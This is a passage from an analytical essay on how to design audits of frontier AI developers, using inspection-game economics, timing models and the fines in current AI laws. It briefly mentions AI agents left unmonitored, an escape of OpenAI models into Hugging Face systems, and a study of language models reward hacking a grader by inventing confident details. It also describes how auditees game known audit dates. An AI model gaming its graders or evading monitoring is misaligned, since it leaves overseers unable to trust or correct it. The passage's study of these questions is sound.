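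Their model also includes "habitual compliers", who report honestly whatever the incentives. If almost everyone is honest, auditing may never be worthwhile for the auditor, and the few who are willing to cheat can do so every time. In the developer example, this happens when the auditor thinks there is less than a 5% chance that a company is willing to shirk. An industry's good reputation could therefore leave its one careless company unchecked, unless the auditor has a reason to audit other than the expected reward.

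Commitment also removes the paradox of penalties. If the sanction doubles, a committed auditor needs to audit only slightly more than 5% of the time, and the developer still always complies. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove more generally that when an agency commits to audit rates and the people it audits respond in the way that is worst for it, heavier penalties or cheaper audits can only help the agency. Von Stengel finds a similar advantage when an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over many periods. If the inspector commits to the random schedule it would have used anyway, it gets lawful behaviour for as long as it has visits left.

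Economists have also asked which rule a committed auditor should choose. In 1979 Robert Townsend studied "costly state verification", in which one party must pay to check another's report, as when a lender checks a borrower's claim to have made no profit. He showed by example that checking some reports at random can be better than following a fixed rule about which to check.

Kim Border and Joel Sobel found in 1987 that a tax authority maximises revenue by auditing low reports more often than high ones, because people with something to hide report low amounts. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png found in 1989 that when taxpayers dislike risk, the best policy is to leave every taxpayer some chance of not being audited and to reward those whom an audit shows to be honest.

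The argument against auditing every time is that it costs more than deterrence requires. If a guaranteed audit and a $100 million sanction deter a company from an unsafe practice that would save it $10 million, so does a 90% chance of an audit. The auditor can keep lowering the rate until the expected penalty only just exceeds the saving.

Audit rates should therefore differ. Das and colleagues set them so that the most tempting false claims are about equally attractive, which means auditing claims more often when they would bring in more money. Suppose three safety measures cost $5 million, $10 million and $30 million, and the sanction for skipping any of them is $100 million. Deterring a developer from skipping them would take audit rates of just over 5%, 10% and 30%. With the same effort spread evenly, an auditor would check each about 15% of the time, which is more than necessary for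 the two cheaper measures but too little for the most expensive one.

Someone has to hold the auditor to its commitment. Janet McCubbin, who reviewed both families of models for the US Treasury, concluded that tax policymakers and the tax administrator may need to coordinate closely. For AI developers, a legal duty to hold a yearly audit stops the auditor from skipping a year, but the auditor can still skip a particular set of logs. Developers might also expect fewer of the FRONTIER Act's discretionary assessments after a run of clean reports.

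A small industry also makes it hard to tell when an auditor has broken its commitment. If an auditor promises a 10% chance of a spot check each year, a developer that goes five years without one has little evidence of a broken promise, since that would happen 59% of the time even if the auditor kept its word. Drawing lots in front of witnesses would be more convincing than publishing a rate.

### Hiding the choice or announcing it

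An auditor with few resources can spread its checks thinly over everything or concentrate them. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares this choice to the one facing police who cannot watch every road. Drivers who don't know where the police are face a small risk of being caught everywhere, but if the police announce their location, the risk is large there and zero elsewhere. Lazear applies this to school exams and concludes that when learning takes students a lot of effort, the teacher should announce exactly what the test will cover.

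Suppose an auditor has time to check two of a developer's ten safety practices. If it picks two at random and keeps the choice secret, each practice has a 20% chance of being checked. If a 10% chance is enough to deter the developer from neglecting a practice, secret random selection protects all ten, while announcing the two in advance protects only those two. If deterrence requires a 30% chance, secret random selection protects none, while announcing still protects two.

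The auditor can do better than either by publishing a shortlist and drawing the two checks from it at random. With six practices on the list, each has a 33% chance of being checked, which is enough to protect all six.

| Risk needed to deter | Protected if the choice is hidden | Protected if two are announced | Protected by the best shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 30% | 0 | 2 | 6 |
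| 60% | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Keeping the target secret strengthens deterrence when the sanction is large compared with the cost of the safety measure, and weakens it when the sanction is small. If the sanction is $100 million and audits always detect a fault, a developer has reason to adopt a $10 million measure once the chance of an audit reaches 10%, and a $60 million measure once it reaches 60%. An auditor that can protect only three practices should pick the three whose failure would do the most damage.

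The table leaves out the possibility that a developer moves effort from other practices to the announced ones, which would make a shortlist less attractive. It also assumes that the developer knows the odds. If the developer overestimates them, hiding the choice works better than the table shows.

### Random crackdowns

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) studies police who choose a target group arbitrarily and then announce it. Suppose that half of 100 people would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were sure to be caught. The police can check 50 people and cannot tell the two types apart. If they check at random, everyone faces a 50% risk, which deters nobody, so half the population offends. If they instead announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half of each type, only the potential criminals with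 other eye colours offend, and the crime rate falls from one half to one quarter.

Whether crackdowns help depends on how people respond as the risk of being caught rises. If each increase in policing deters fewer people than the last, the police should treat everyone alike. Crackdowns help when a moderate risk deters few people but a high risk deters many. In either case, to minimise crime with fixed resources, the police never need more than two levels of intensity.

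Eeckhout and colleagues criticise Lazear's rule for leaving the unannounced part with no checks at all. Return to the ten safety practices, and suppose that a 10% risk is enough for five of them while the other five need 30%. The auditor cannot tell which are which:

- A random choice among all ten gives each a 20% risk and protects five.
- A shortlist of six protects six and leaves the other four unprotected.
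- Two tiers, with five practices at 30% and five at 10%, protect 7.5 on average.

The two-tier scheme still uses only two checks. The auditor announces five priority practices, draws the first check from those, and tosses a coin to decide whether the second comes from the same five or from the remaining practices.

The paper's data come from speed checks in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders between 2000 and 2003. Police announced that they would monitor a stretch of highway within a six-hour window, but hid the radar and did not reveal which direction it would cover. They planned the checks at least a month ahead and rotated them fairly mechanically, so the announcements were not simply a response to bad driving. Police also ran unannounced checks, which recorded how people drove without a warning.

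| Highway | Chance of monitoring, unannounced | Chance of monitoring, announced | Fall in share of vehicles speeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | 0.8% | 20% | 5.0–15.5% |
| A14 | 1.7% | 24% | 8.0–18.7% |

The ranges come from different statistical models. Estimates for a third road, the R4, ran from 1.9% to 8.6%, but police announced only 11 checks there over the whole period. In two of the three models, the effect was not distinguishable from zero.

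These falls are modest for such large increases in risk. Without an announcement, about 5% of vehicles on the A14 were speeding, and the announcement lowered that share by roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Most speeders either had not heard the announcement or accepted the risk. The paper still concludes that the policy was close to efficient, because each ticket cost only about 50 cents to process and slower driving saves lives.

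The theory assumes that people cannot easily move from the heavily policed group to the other. That is plausible for eye colour and fairly plausible for drivers who would have to take slow country roads instead. It is less plausible for a company that can move risky work from a team on the priority list to one that is not.

Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan tried drunk-driving checks without officially announcing them. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers*, randomised locations made the checkpoints harder for drivers to find and avoid, and night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25%. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) uses data from this experiment to model drivers who learn about enforcement over time. Such learning takes repeated encounters, so an AI developer audited once a year would learn slowly from experience,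 though it could learn faster by reading the audit contract.

### Selecting among a handful of developers

Tax authorities combine random selection with selection by risk. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service does this. Each year the agency picks about 15,000 returns by a stratified random draw and examines them almost line by line. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train the model that scores other returns for risk. Most of its other audits target returns that look likely to yield money.

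Henderson and colleagues tested selection methods on nine years of the random audits. Choosing the returns with the highest predicted yield brought in a lot of revenue but gave badly biased estimates of overall evasion, because the agency learned little about the returns it considered safe. Adding even a small share of random picks greatly reduced the bias. The drawback of random audits is that many of them fall on people who have done nothing wrong.

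Much of this does not apply to choosing among AI companies. If an auditor picked one of five developers at random each year, any given developer would have about a 50% chance of going unaudited over a three-year period. One result a year would also be too little data to improve a risk model much. A single developer's shortcut could cause a disaster, so auditing all of them makes more sense than a lottery. Illinois will require audits of all the large ones.

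Random choice is more useful *inside* a company, where there are thousands of systems and millions of records. If 1% of a developer's agent transcripts show a fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty transcript. An auditor could focus most of its checks where a failure would be worst or where skipping a safeguard saves the most, and choose the rest at random so that any area could be inspected.

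An auditor who chose what to check only by risk would rely heavily on the company's own warning signs. Unmonitored agents, like those METR found at Anthropic, generate no alerts. An auditor sampling at random could find them, but only by drawing from a complete list of the company's agents, which the monitoring records could not provide.

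## Should a developer know when the audit will come?

From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit of every large developer, so each one will know that an audit is coming. The date and the content can still be random. Choosing the content at random works much as it does in the one-period inspection game. Random timing adds a new problem, because a developer can change its behaviour during the year as the chance of an audit rises and falls.

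An unannounced visit can still be easy to predict. Inspectors of US nursing homes usually arrive without warning, but often on a fairly regular cycle. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) find that the homes put in less effort after an inspection, when another is unlikely, and more as the next one approaches. Patient survival follows the same pattern. Using a model fitted to these data, they estimate that truly unpredictable timing would increase effort as much as inspecting 10% more often (12% in another version of the abstract). An AI developer audited every autumn might behave similarly, even if the auditor didn't announce the week.

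### One audit in twelve months

Suppose auditors visit a developer once a year, on the last day of some month, and a shortfall costs the developer $15 million. The developer looks only at this year's costs. It is considering two safety practices, and work on either costs $1 million a month.

The fast practice is clearing the backlog of alerts from the developer's monitors and removing access that staff no longer need. This takes one month, but the benefit lapses as soon as the work stops. The slow practice is rebuilding the systems that protect the model's weights, which takes twelve months and has no benefit until it is finished.

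If the developer knows that the audit will come in December, it neglects the fast work for eleven months, does it only in December, and passes, saving $11 million. But to pass on the slow work, it has to start in January and continue all year. It does this because the $12 million cost is less than the sanction.

Now the auditor picks the month at random and keeps it secret. In January the chance of an audit is one in twelve, so skipping the fast work would save the developer $1 million but cost it $1.25 million on average, and it does the work. If no auditor comes, the chance rises to one in eleven in February and reaches certainty by December, so the developer carries on. After the audit, the developer won't face another until next year, so it stops. On average it does 6.5 months of work.

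Hiding the audit date backfires for the slow practice, because the developer can pass only if the audit falls in December. The developer never starts, since starting in January would cost an average of $6.5 million before the auditor arrived and avoid an expected loss of only $1.25 million. The sanction would have to reach $78 million to make starting worthwhile.

| Type of audit | Months of fast work | Months of slow work |
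|---|---|---|
| Known month (December) | 1 | 12 |
| Hidden month | 6.5 on average | 0 |
| Hidden month, auditor accepts work that is on schedule | 6.5 on average | 6.5 on average |
| Known month, auditor can check the whole year's work | 12 | 12 |
| Separate draw every month, with a 1 in 12 chance | 12 | 0 |

If the auditor accepts unfinished work that is on schedule, the developer has a reason to start the slow practice, but it can also stop halfway once the auditor has left. A real developer would expect another audit the next year, which would give it some reason to finish.

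Laxer compliance after an audit with a hidden date is a general problem when visits are limited. In von Stengel's model, once the inspector has used its last visit, the other side breaks the rules whenever it would gain by doing so. An inspector with a single visit does best to pick the period at random, with equal probability for each, but with a higher probability for the last if getting caught carries a penalty.

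A separate draw every month would remove the slack, because a visit in March would not make one in April any less likely. But it would leave a 35% chance of no audit in a given year, so it would not satisfy a law requiring yearly audits. A regulator could instead guarantee one audit a year and add a 7% chance of a second visit in each month after it. With a $15 million sanction, that would be enough to keep the fast work going all year, and it would require fewer than one extra visit every two years on average. Unannounced visits do have practical drawbacks, however. The extra assessments in the FRONTIER Act could serve this purpose if the official who orders them chose some of the dates at random.

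Good records can substitute for surprise. If an auditor who arrives in December can see that nobody reviewed any alerts between January and November, the developer gains nothing from knowing the date. This works only if the records are complete, and Anthropic's monitoring logs were incomplete when METR tested the system. Hiding the date is therefore most useful for practices that a developer can fix quickly and that leave no reliable trace when neglected.

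### When a constant chance beats a schedule

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a regulator that repeatedly inspects a firm whose quality is either high or low. Quality is redrawn at random times, and is more likely to come out high the harder the firm is working at that moment. The public learns the true quality only when the regulator inspects and publishes the result. The firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high, and pays no fines. The regulator can commit to any pattern of inspection dates, and wants the best pattern that keeps the firm working as hard as it can at all times.

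The firm will do so if, at every moment,

average of *e*^(−(*r* + *λ*)*T*) ≥ *k*(*r* + *λ*)/*λ*.

Here *T* is the time until the next inspection, *λ* is how often chance redraws the quality, and *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future income. The cost of effort is *k*, on a scale where a perfect reputation earns 1. The left side measures the firm's incentive to make an effort, which is weaker when the next inspection is further away, partly because the firm cares less about the distant future and partly because another redraw may undo today's work before an inspector sees it.

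Under a fixed schedule, this pressure is lowest just after an inspection and highest just before the next. The regulator has to inspect often enough to motivate the firm at the low point, so the pressure is higher than necessary the rest of the time. A constant chance of inspection holds the pressure at exactly the required level. Varas and colleagues prove that inspecting at random in this way is the cheapest way to keep the firm working.

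The saving can be large. In one of their numerical illustrations, *r* is 0.1, *k* is 0.2 and *λ* is 1. If the unit of time is a year, the condition gives the middle column below. The last column uses a *λ* of 12 instead, which means quality can change about once a month.

| Inspection pattern | Quality redrawn yearly | Quality redrawn monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Every 16 months | Every 7 weeks |
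| Constant chance | Every 39 months on average | Every 4 months on average |

In both columns, random timing needs fewer than half as many inspections as predictable timing. But a yearly audit, whether random or predictable, is too rare for a practice that can lapse within weeks. Audits could be further apart if the sanction were heavier than the loss of reputation in this model.

The case for scheduled audits applies when a regulator wants to know a firm's quality for reasons other than deterrence, such as acting on a hazard before it causes an accident. A second inspection a week after the first would teach the regulator very little. It does better to wait until it has become uncertain again, and the best time for the next inspection is therefore predictable.

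When both motives matter, the best policy can combine the two patterns. After each inspection, the firm is not inspected again for a fixed period. When that period ends, the firm faces some chance of an immediate inspection, and if none comes, the chance of inspection stays constant from then on. A regulator with many firms can do this by keeping two lists, one of recently inspected firms that it leaves alone and one of all other firms, from which it draws at random. An AI auditor could keep similar lists of one developer's systems.

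A fixed schedule works better when inspections are cheap, because a regulator that wants information will then visit often enough to keep the firm from shirking anyway. Random timing works better when effort is expensive for the firm, because the firm is then more tempted to shirk. Varas and colleagues cite restaurant hygiene inspections as an example of random timing and aircraft maintenance checks, some of which happen every 400 to 600 flight hours, as an example of a schedule. They suggest that a schedule suits safety inspections when finding a hazard could prevent a disaster and the operator already cares about quality.

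AI audits have features of both examples. Discovering a dangerous fault early would be extremely valuable, which favours frequent scheduled reviews. But developers also have strong commercial reasons to cut corners, and some shortcuts are easy to reverse before a scheduled visit. The model leaves out fines and self-reporting. Varas and colleagues expect that limited fines would shift the balance towards scheduled reviews.

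### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

In their model, an inspection reveals the firm's current quality, so a firm that has neglected its work can still recover before the inspection. The problem is different if the auditor can detect past neglect. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a model by Ball and Knoepfle in which the best timing for inspections depends on whether effort mainly promotes breakthroughs or prevents breakdowns.

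A company runs a project that ends in either a breakthrough, such as a discovery, or a breakdown, such as a disaster. Work speeds up breakthroughs and shirking causes breakdowns. The company earns an income while the project lasts, and without inspections it would prefer to shirk. The inspector commits to a pattern of inspection dates and shuts the project down if an inspection uncovers shirking. In the simplest version of the model, shirking always leaves permanent evidence. The inspector looks for the cheapest pattern that keeps the company working.

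Inspecting with a constant chance is cheapest when work mainly prevents breakdowns, while inspecting at regular intervals is cheapest when it mainly speeds up breakthroughs. When the two effects are equal, neither pattern has an advantage.

Random timing can help because an inspector can punish a shirker only if the project still exists. Suppose neglect is so dangerous that half of the remaining neglected projects end in disaster every six months. An inspection after 12 months would find only 25% of shirkers still running. If the inspector instead tossed a coin to choose between month 1 and month 23, the average date would be the same, but the chance of reaching a shirker would rise to 48% because the early visit would nearly always arrive in time. This exact lottery wouldn't work, since a company that saw no inspector in month 1 would know it was safe from inspection for almost two years.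 A constant chance of inspection keeps the early threat without creating a safe period.

When a project ends with a breakthrough, shirking makes it last longer. A company that shirks will probably still be working on the project when a distant inspection comes, whereas an honest company may well have finished, making the inspection unnecessary. If the timing were random, some inspections would come early, when a visit to an honest company is most likely to be wasted.

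Imperfect inspections strengthen the case for a fixed schedule. If evidence of shirking builds up slowly, a company that has just passed an inspection would probably pass another one soon afterwards, so the inspector should space them out. Inspecting at regular intervals can then be best even for some work that mainly prevents breakdowns. If the danger of breakdown is great enough, the best policy is again a period without inspections followed by inspections at random times. Random timing is also best if a company can quickly remove the evidence by returning to work, as a student crams before an exam.

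Most of an AI developer's everyday safety work, such as running monitors, restricting access and reviewing alerts, exists to prevent breakdowns, so the breakdown case is the closest match, though a loose one. Random timing works better in that case because neglect often ends the project before a scheduled inspector arrives. But an AI developer will very probably still be in business after leaving some of its agents unmonitored for a year. Even the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's live systems did not put OpenAI out of business. When neglect rarely ends a project, this advantage of random timing is small. A better argument for surprise is that a developer can easily tidy up before a known date.

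Safety *research* is closer to the breakthrough case. Like the developer rebuilding its security in the example above, a team looking for a reliable way to detect deception by a model may need many months before it has results. Reviews on agreed dates suit this work better than a visit in a random week.

A review can also come too late to be very useful. Cetemen and colleagues model an employer who can pay only limited bonuses and uses a worker's future opportunities as an extra reward. A later review gives the employer better evidence about the worker's effort but leaves fewer opportunities to offer or withhold. They find that choosing the date at random can ease this trade-off. An auditor of AI models may face a similar trade-off, because waiting until after a release would produce more evidence but remove the threat of delaying it.

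Self-reporting provides another argument for a schedule. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a regulator that wants a company to comply and to admit when it hasn't, but can verify what the company tells it only through costly inspections. In the model, the regulator gets the most compliance from periodic inspections, which it suspends while the company reports that it is out of compliance. The result is relevant to AI because some state laws already require developers to report safety incidents. If auditors mainly check whether those reports are honest, announcing the date may not weaken the audit.

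### A simulation with secret dates

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tests what a company can get away with when it knows the audit dates. In the simulation, a company reports a measure of its performance in each of twelve rounds, and an auditor checks four of those rounds. The setting is loosely based on the EU's rules for large online platforms, where twelve six-monthly reports would take six years.

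One simulated company knows which four of the 12 rounds will be audited. It reports honestly in those rounds and overstates its performance by five percentage points in the other eight, much as air pollution is heavier on days without monitoring. The auditor doesn't catch it in any of 30 runs. Choosing the dates at random makes no difference if the company then learns them. A rule that increases auditing after a suspicious result doesn't help either, because the auditor never sees one.

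Burnat and Davidson then keep the random draw private and try two companies that do not know the dates:

- One overstates its performance in every round. The auditor catches it in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 rounds have passed.
- The other guesses four dates and reports honestly only on those. The auditor catches it in all 30 runs too, after an average of 2.1 rounds.

Guessing fails because a random choice of four dates out of twelve matches the auditor's exact choice only once in 495 tries.

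The results come from simulated companies that gain nothing by cheating, face no penalty and do not change course after the auditor catches them. The company that overstates every report even misreports in more rounds than the one that knows the dates. The results therefore support the claim that secret dates help an auditor *detect* misreporting, but provide no estimate of how much secrecy would deter it.

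Another trick in the simulation works even if the auditor checks every round. The company bases its report on 100 records instead of 1,000. This widens the margin of error from about three percentage points to almost ten, so the auditor dismisses a five-point overstatement as noise. A rule that flags any report based on fewer than 500 records exposes the trick at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest company that had only 100 records to report.

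## How large must the penalty be, and can it replace frequent audits?

Random dates and secret targets make each audit a stronger deterrent, but audits still cost money, whereas a legislature can raise a fine at almost no cost. Becker's theory implies that rare audits with large fines deter a risk-neutral company as effectively as frequent audits with small fines, and cost less to run.

To deter the developer that could save $10 million by leaving some of its AI agents unmonitored, a yearly audit with a 60% chance of detecting the gap requires a sanction of about $17 million. If audits happen once a century on average, the sanction must be about $1.7 billion. At $1 million per audit, yearly audits cost $1 million a year, while audits once a century cost an average of $10,000 a year. One audit every 10,000 years with a sanction of $170 billion would also satisfy the condition *p* × *d* × *S*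 ≥ *c*.

### Why huge fines are a poor substitute

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in 1979 that the argument changes when people dislike risk. A rare, ruinous fine then deters strongly, but it also imposes a large risk on anyone who might still have to pay it, which reduces social welfare. The best policy can therefore be a moderate fine with frequent checks.

This objection is weaker for companies, which Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes as typically risk-neutral. But auditors can wrongly fault a careful developer. If they did so in one audit out of ten, a developer audited yearly would occasionally lose $17 million. Auditing it once a century would cost it the same on average, but a single mistake would cost it $1.7 billion.

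A company also cannot lose more than it has. If it could cause more harm than it can pay for, it has too little reason to be careful, which Shavell analysed in 1986 as the "judgment-proof" problem. For the richest developers, this limit is far above any likely fine. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand. But the Illinois law covers any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue, and some of these may have much less to lose. A developer with $200 million would lose at most $200 million from a $1.7 billion sanction. Auditors would then have to come about once every 12 years, instead of once a century, to protect the $10 million measure.

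If every violation carries the maximum fine, a developer that has already committed one has little reason to avoid another. Economists call the missing incentive marginal deterrence. Suppose the fine is $1 billion for any shortfall, with a 2% chance of getting caught, so the expected penalty is $20 million. The developer skips a safeguard that costs $50 million. If one fine covers everything an audit finds, the developer can also skip $10 million of monitoring without raising its expected penalty, although the fine would have deterred it from skipping the monitoring alone. Separate fines of $3 billion for the safeguard and $600 million for the monitoring would deter it from skipping either.

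Courts may also refuse to impose an extreme fine. James Andreoni argued in 1991 that judges and juries want stronger proof when the penalty is heavier, so raising the penalty can lower the chance of a conviction. If a court would impose a $10 million fine in 90% of proven cases but a $100 million fine in only 9%, the tenfold increase adds nothing to deterrence. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission's fines to be proportionate and allows the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce them.

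Rare audits also leave a developer largely to find its own faults. A heavy fine gives it a reason to look, but its staff may still overlook a fault that an outsider might notice. If auditors come once a century, that fault could cause an accident long before anyone finds it.

### Auditing past offenders more often

In 1988, Winston Harrington proposed a different way to reduce the number of audits. He wanted to explain why most US firms seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time, even though inspectors came rarely and agencies seldom fined the violators they caught. In his model, the regulator keeps two lists. It inspects firms on the normal list infrequently and moves any violator it catches to a watch list, where inspections are more frequent and fines are heavier. A firm can return to the normal list by passing an inspection.

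Suppose a safety measure costs $6 million a year and the maximum fine is $3 million. If auditors came every year and fined every violation, the developer would save money by skipping the measure and paying. Now suppose there are two lists:

- On the normal list, the developer has a 50% chance of an audit each year. If it fails, it gets a warning and moves to the watch list.
- On the watch list, it has an audit every year. If it fails, it pays $3 million and stays there. If it passes, it returns to the normal list.

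The developer's cheapest plan is to skip the measure on the normal list and take it on the watch list. It then spends an average of two years on the normal list for each year on the watch list, so the measure costs it an average of $2 million a year. Never complying would eventually cost it $3 million a year. Because skipping the measure on the watch list would keep the developer there, a $3 million fine is enough to make it take a $6 million measure while on that list, with two audits every three years instead of one every year.

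But the measure is in place only a third of the time. That could be a good result for a pollutant whose harm depends on the total released, but it is much worse for a safeguard against catastrophe, because a disaster could happen in the two unprotected years. Illinois also requires a yearly audit of every large developer, so a regulator there couldn't skip audits of well-behaved companies. An auditor could still apply the two-list approach within a company by returning more often to practices that failed last time. The FRONTIER Act's extra assessments, which can check whether a developer has made recommended corrections, would also fit this approach.

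In Harrington's model, a violation stays the same after an inspector finds it. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that can pay to redesign its violation after getting caught, so the regulator has to detect it again. When sanctions are limited, the firm may comply from the start, violate until the regulator catches it, or keep redesigning the violation indefinitely.

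As a simplified example, suppose a shortcut saves a developer $1 million a month, the fine is $3 million, and disguising the shortcut in a new form costs $2 million.

| Average time to detection | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| More than 5 months | Takes the shortcut, pays the fine, redesigns the shortcut and continues |
| 3 to 5 months | Takes the shortcut until caught, then stops |
| Less than 3 months | Never takes the shortcut |

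If the regulator cuts the detection time from twelve months to six, it handles twice as many cases but prevents no harm. Cutting the time to four months makes the developer stop after the first fine. Jin and colleagues find the same kind of threshold in their model, and better monitoring that falls short of it may only create more work.

They also find that the threshold rises if the firm uses AI to make redesign cheaper. In the example, cutting the redesign cost to $500,000 means the regulator must detect the shortcut within three and a half months to stop the cycle, so a yearly audit would be too slow. AI developers can rewrite software quickly, so they may find redesign cheaper than most companies do. If staff have to review every case that an AI monitor flags, false alarms can take up time needed for real violations.

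### The fines in AI laws

The maximum fines in US state laws are small. Illinois's SB 315 caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same figures for the signed law. These caps apply when a large developer misses its yearly audit, breaks its own safety framework, makes a forbidden false statement, or fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident.

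California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* limits the penalty to $1 million per violation. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* sets the same limits as Illinois from 1 January 2027 for New York's RAISE Act, which covers similar duties. In all three states, the attorney general has to go to court to recover the money.

Lawmakers had considered larger penalties. Amendments to California's bill cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly analysis. New York cut its limits from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

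The EU's maximum fine grows with a company's revenue. If the European Commission finds that a provider of general-purpose AI models intentionally or negligently broke the rules, it can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $33.242 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. Anthropic's maximum EU fine would therefore be about $138 million in 2026 and at least $1 billion in 2027.

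The table shows the most expensive measure that each fine could enforce by itself. The last column assumes a 25% chance of an audit and a 60% chance that it finds the shortfall.

| Law | Maximum fine | Enforceable if detection is certain | Enforceable if detection has a 15% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, each violation | $1 million | $1 million | $150,000 |
| Illinois SB 315 and New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $150,000 |
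| Illinois SB 315 and New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $3 million | $450,000 |
| EU AI Act, Anthropic in 2026 | $138 million | $138 million | $21 million |
| EU AI Act, Anthropic in 2027 | At least $1 billion | At least $1 billion | At least $150 million |

A $3 million fine cannot by itself deter a shortfall that saves the developer more than $3 million, even if auditors catch every shortfall. Because *p* and *d* are probabilities, the expected penalty cannot exceed the fine, however frequent or unpredictable the audits are.

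Many safety measures probably cost more than $3 million. The AI tools that METR and Redwood Research used to investigate OpenAI's agents cost about $400,000 for a six-day visit. A developer that ran a similar review every week would spend about $21 million a year on the tools alone.

Delaying a release could cost far more. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, the company takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes. If a new model were delayed by a month, customers could keep using the old ones, but if the delay reduced that month's revenue by just 1%, the company would lose about $57 million. The lost profit would be smaller, because the company would also spend less on serving customers.

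If all three states imposed their maximum fine for the same repeated violation, the total would be $7 million. An attorney general could try to raise the total by counting one long-running failure as several violations. SB 315 charges $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, but its main penalty clause has no daily rate and no rule for counting violations. Illinois would have to prove eight violations and win the maximum fine for each to reach the $21 million cost of the weekly reviews.

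### What else a developer could lose

The other losses that follow from a bad finding could be much larger than the fine.

Developers in Illinois will have to publish their audit reports, and customers might leave after reading a bad one. If Anthropic lost 0.1% of its sales for a year as a result, that would be about $68 million at the third-quarter rate. Nobody knows whether customers would react that strongly, or at all. They might not understand the findings, or might have no better supplier to switch to.

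A government can also take a model off the market. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled them for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

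Anthropic had preliminary revenue of more than $11.5 billion that quarter, according to Fortune (2026), or about $1.8 billion every two weeks. If the withdrawal cost it a tenth of its sales for those two weeks, it lost about $180 million, or 60 times the largest Illinois fine for a single violation. The actual loss is unknown. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that similar actions could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but the article does not estimate the loss.

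The government acted on national security grounds, so the episode provides no evidence about how developers respond to audits, but it does show that a government can quickly remove a leading model from the market. In the EU, a removal could follow from an evaluation, because *Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. But withdrawing a popular model would also hurt its users, so a regulator may hesitate to do it over a modest shortfall, and developers may expect that hesitation.

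People harmed by an AI system may be able to sue. SB 315 does not let them sue for breaches of the Act, but it leaves their other legal rights intact. Lawsuits can be expensive, but they usually come after the harm.

Insurance could bring some of that cost forward. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $10 billion of damage, and concludes from an audit that unmonitored agents raise the yearly chance of a full claim from 0.1% to 0.3%. Expected claims rise by $20 million a year, so the insurer has reason to raise the premium by about as much. The developer would pay the increase every year until it fixed the problem, even if no accident happened.

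Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring and pricing outweigh this effect. Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, thinks this is possible for frontier AI but unlikely without government intervention. Trout proposes requiring developers to buy cover for catastrophes, ideally from a specialised insurer they own jointly, and barring each from insuring itself through a subsidiary.

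### Evidence on certainty and severity

Research on crime suggests that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the size of the punishment. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the evidence for certainty was far more consistent than the evidence for severity. The evidence on certainty mostly concerned the chance of arrest, and much of the evidence on severity concerned prison sentences. Adding years to an already long sentence may deter few people because they discount the distant future. That explanation may not apply to a company weighing a fine against this year's savings.

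Results are less consistent in laboratory tax experiments, where participants earn money, choose how much to report and face random audits. In a small experiment in 1978, Nehemia Friedland, Shlomo Maital and Aryeh Rutenberg found that large fines deterred evasion better than frequent audits. Later experiments by James Alm and colleagues generally found that fines and audit rates both had modest effects, with audit rates having the larger effect. The stakes in these experiments are tiny compared with those facing an AI company.

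In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Du and colleagues tested the trade-off on small language models, which they trained to write answers that would score well with an automated grader. The grader was imperfect, so a model could raise its score without writing better answers, for example by adding formatting or inventing confident details.

In some training runs, the researchers audited a random share of the answers. An audit replaced the original score with one from two graders that were more reliable, and deducted a fine if the original score was too high by more than a set margin. The fine was a multiple of the excess. The researchers varied the chance of an audit and the size of the fine, but kept the product of the two constant. Under Becker's theory, every combination should deter equally.

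Two other AI models compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before this stage of training. The last column shows how often they chose the new answers.

| Audit chance | Fine multiple | New answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
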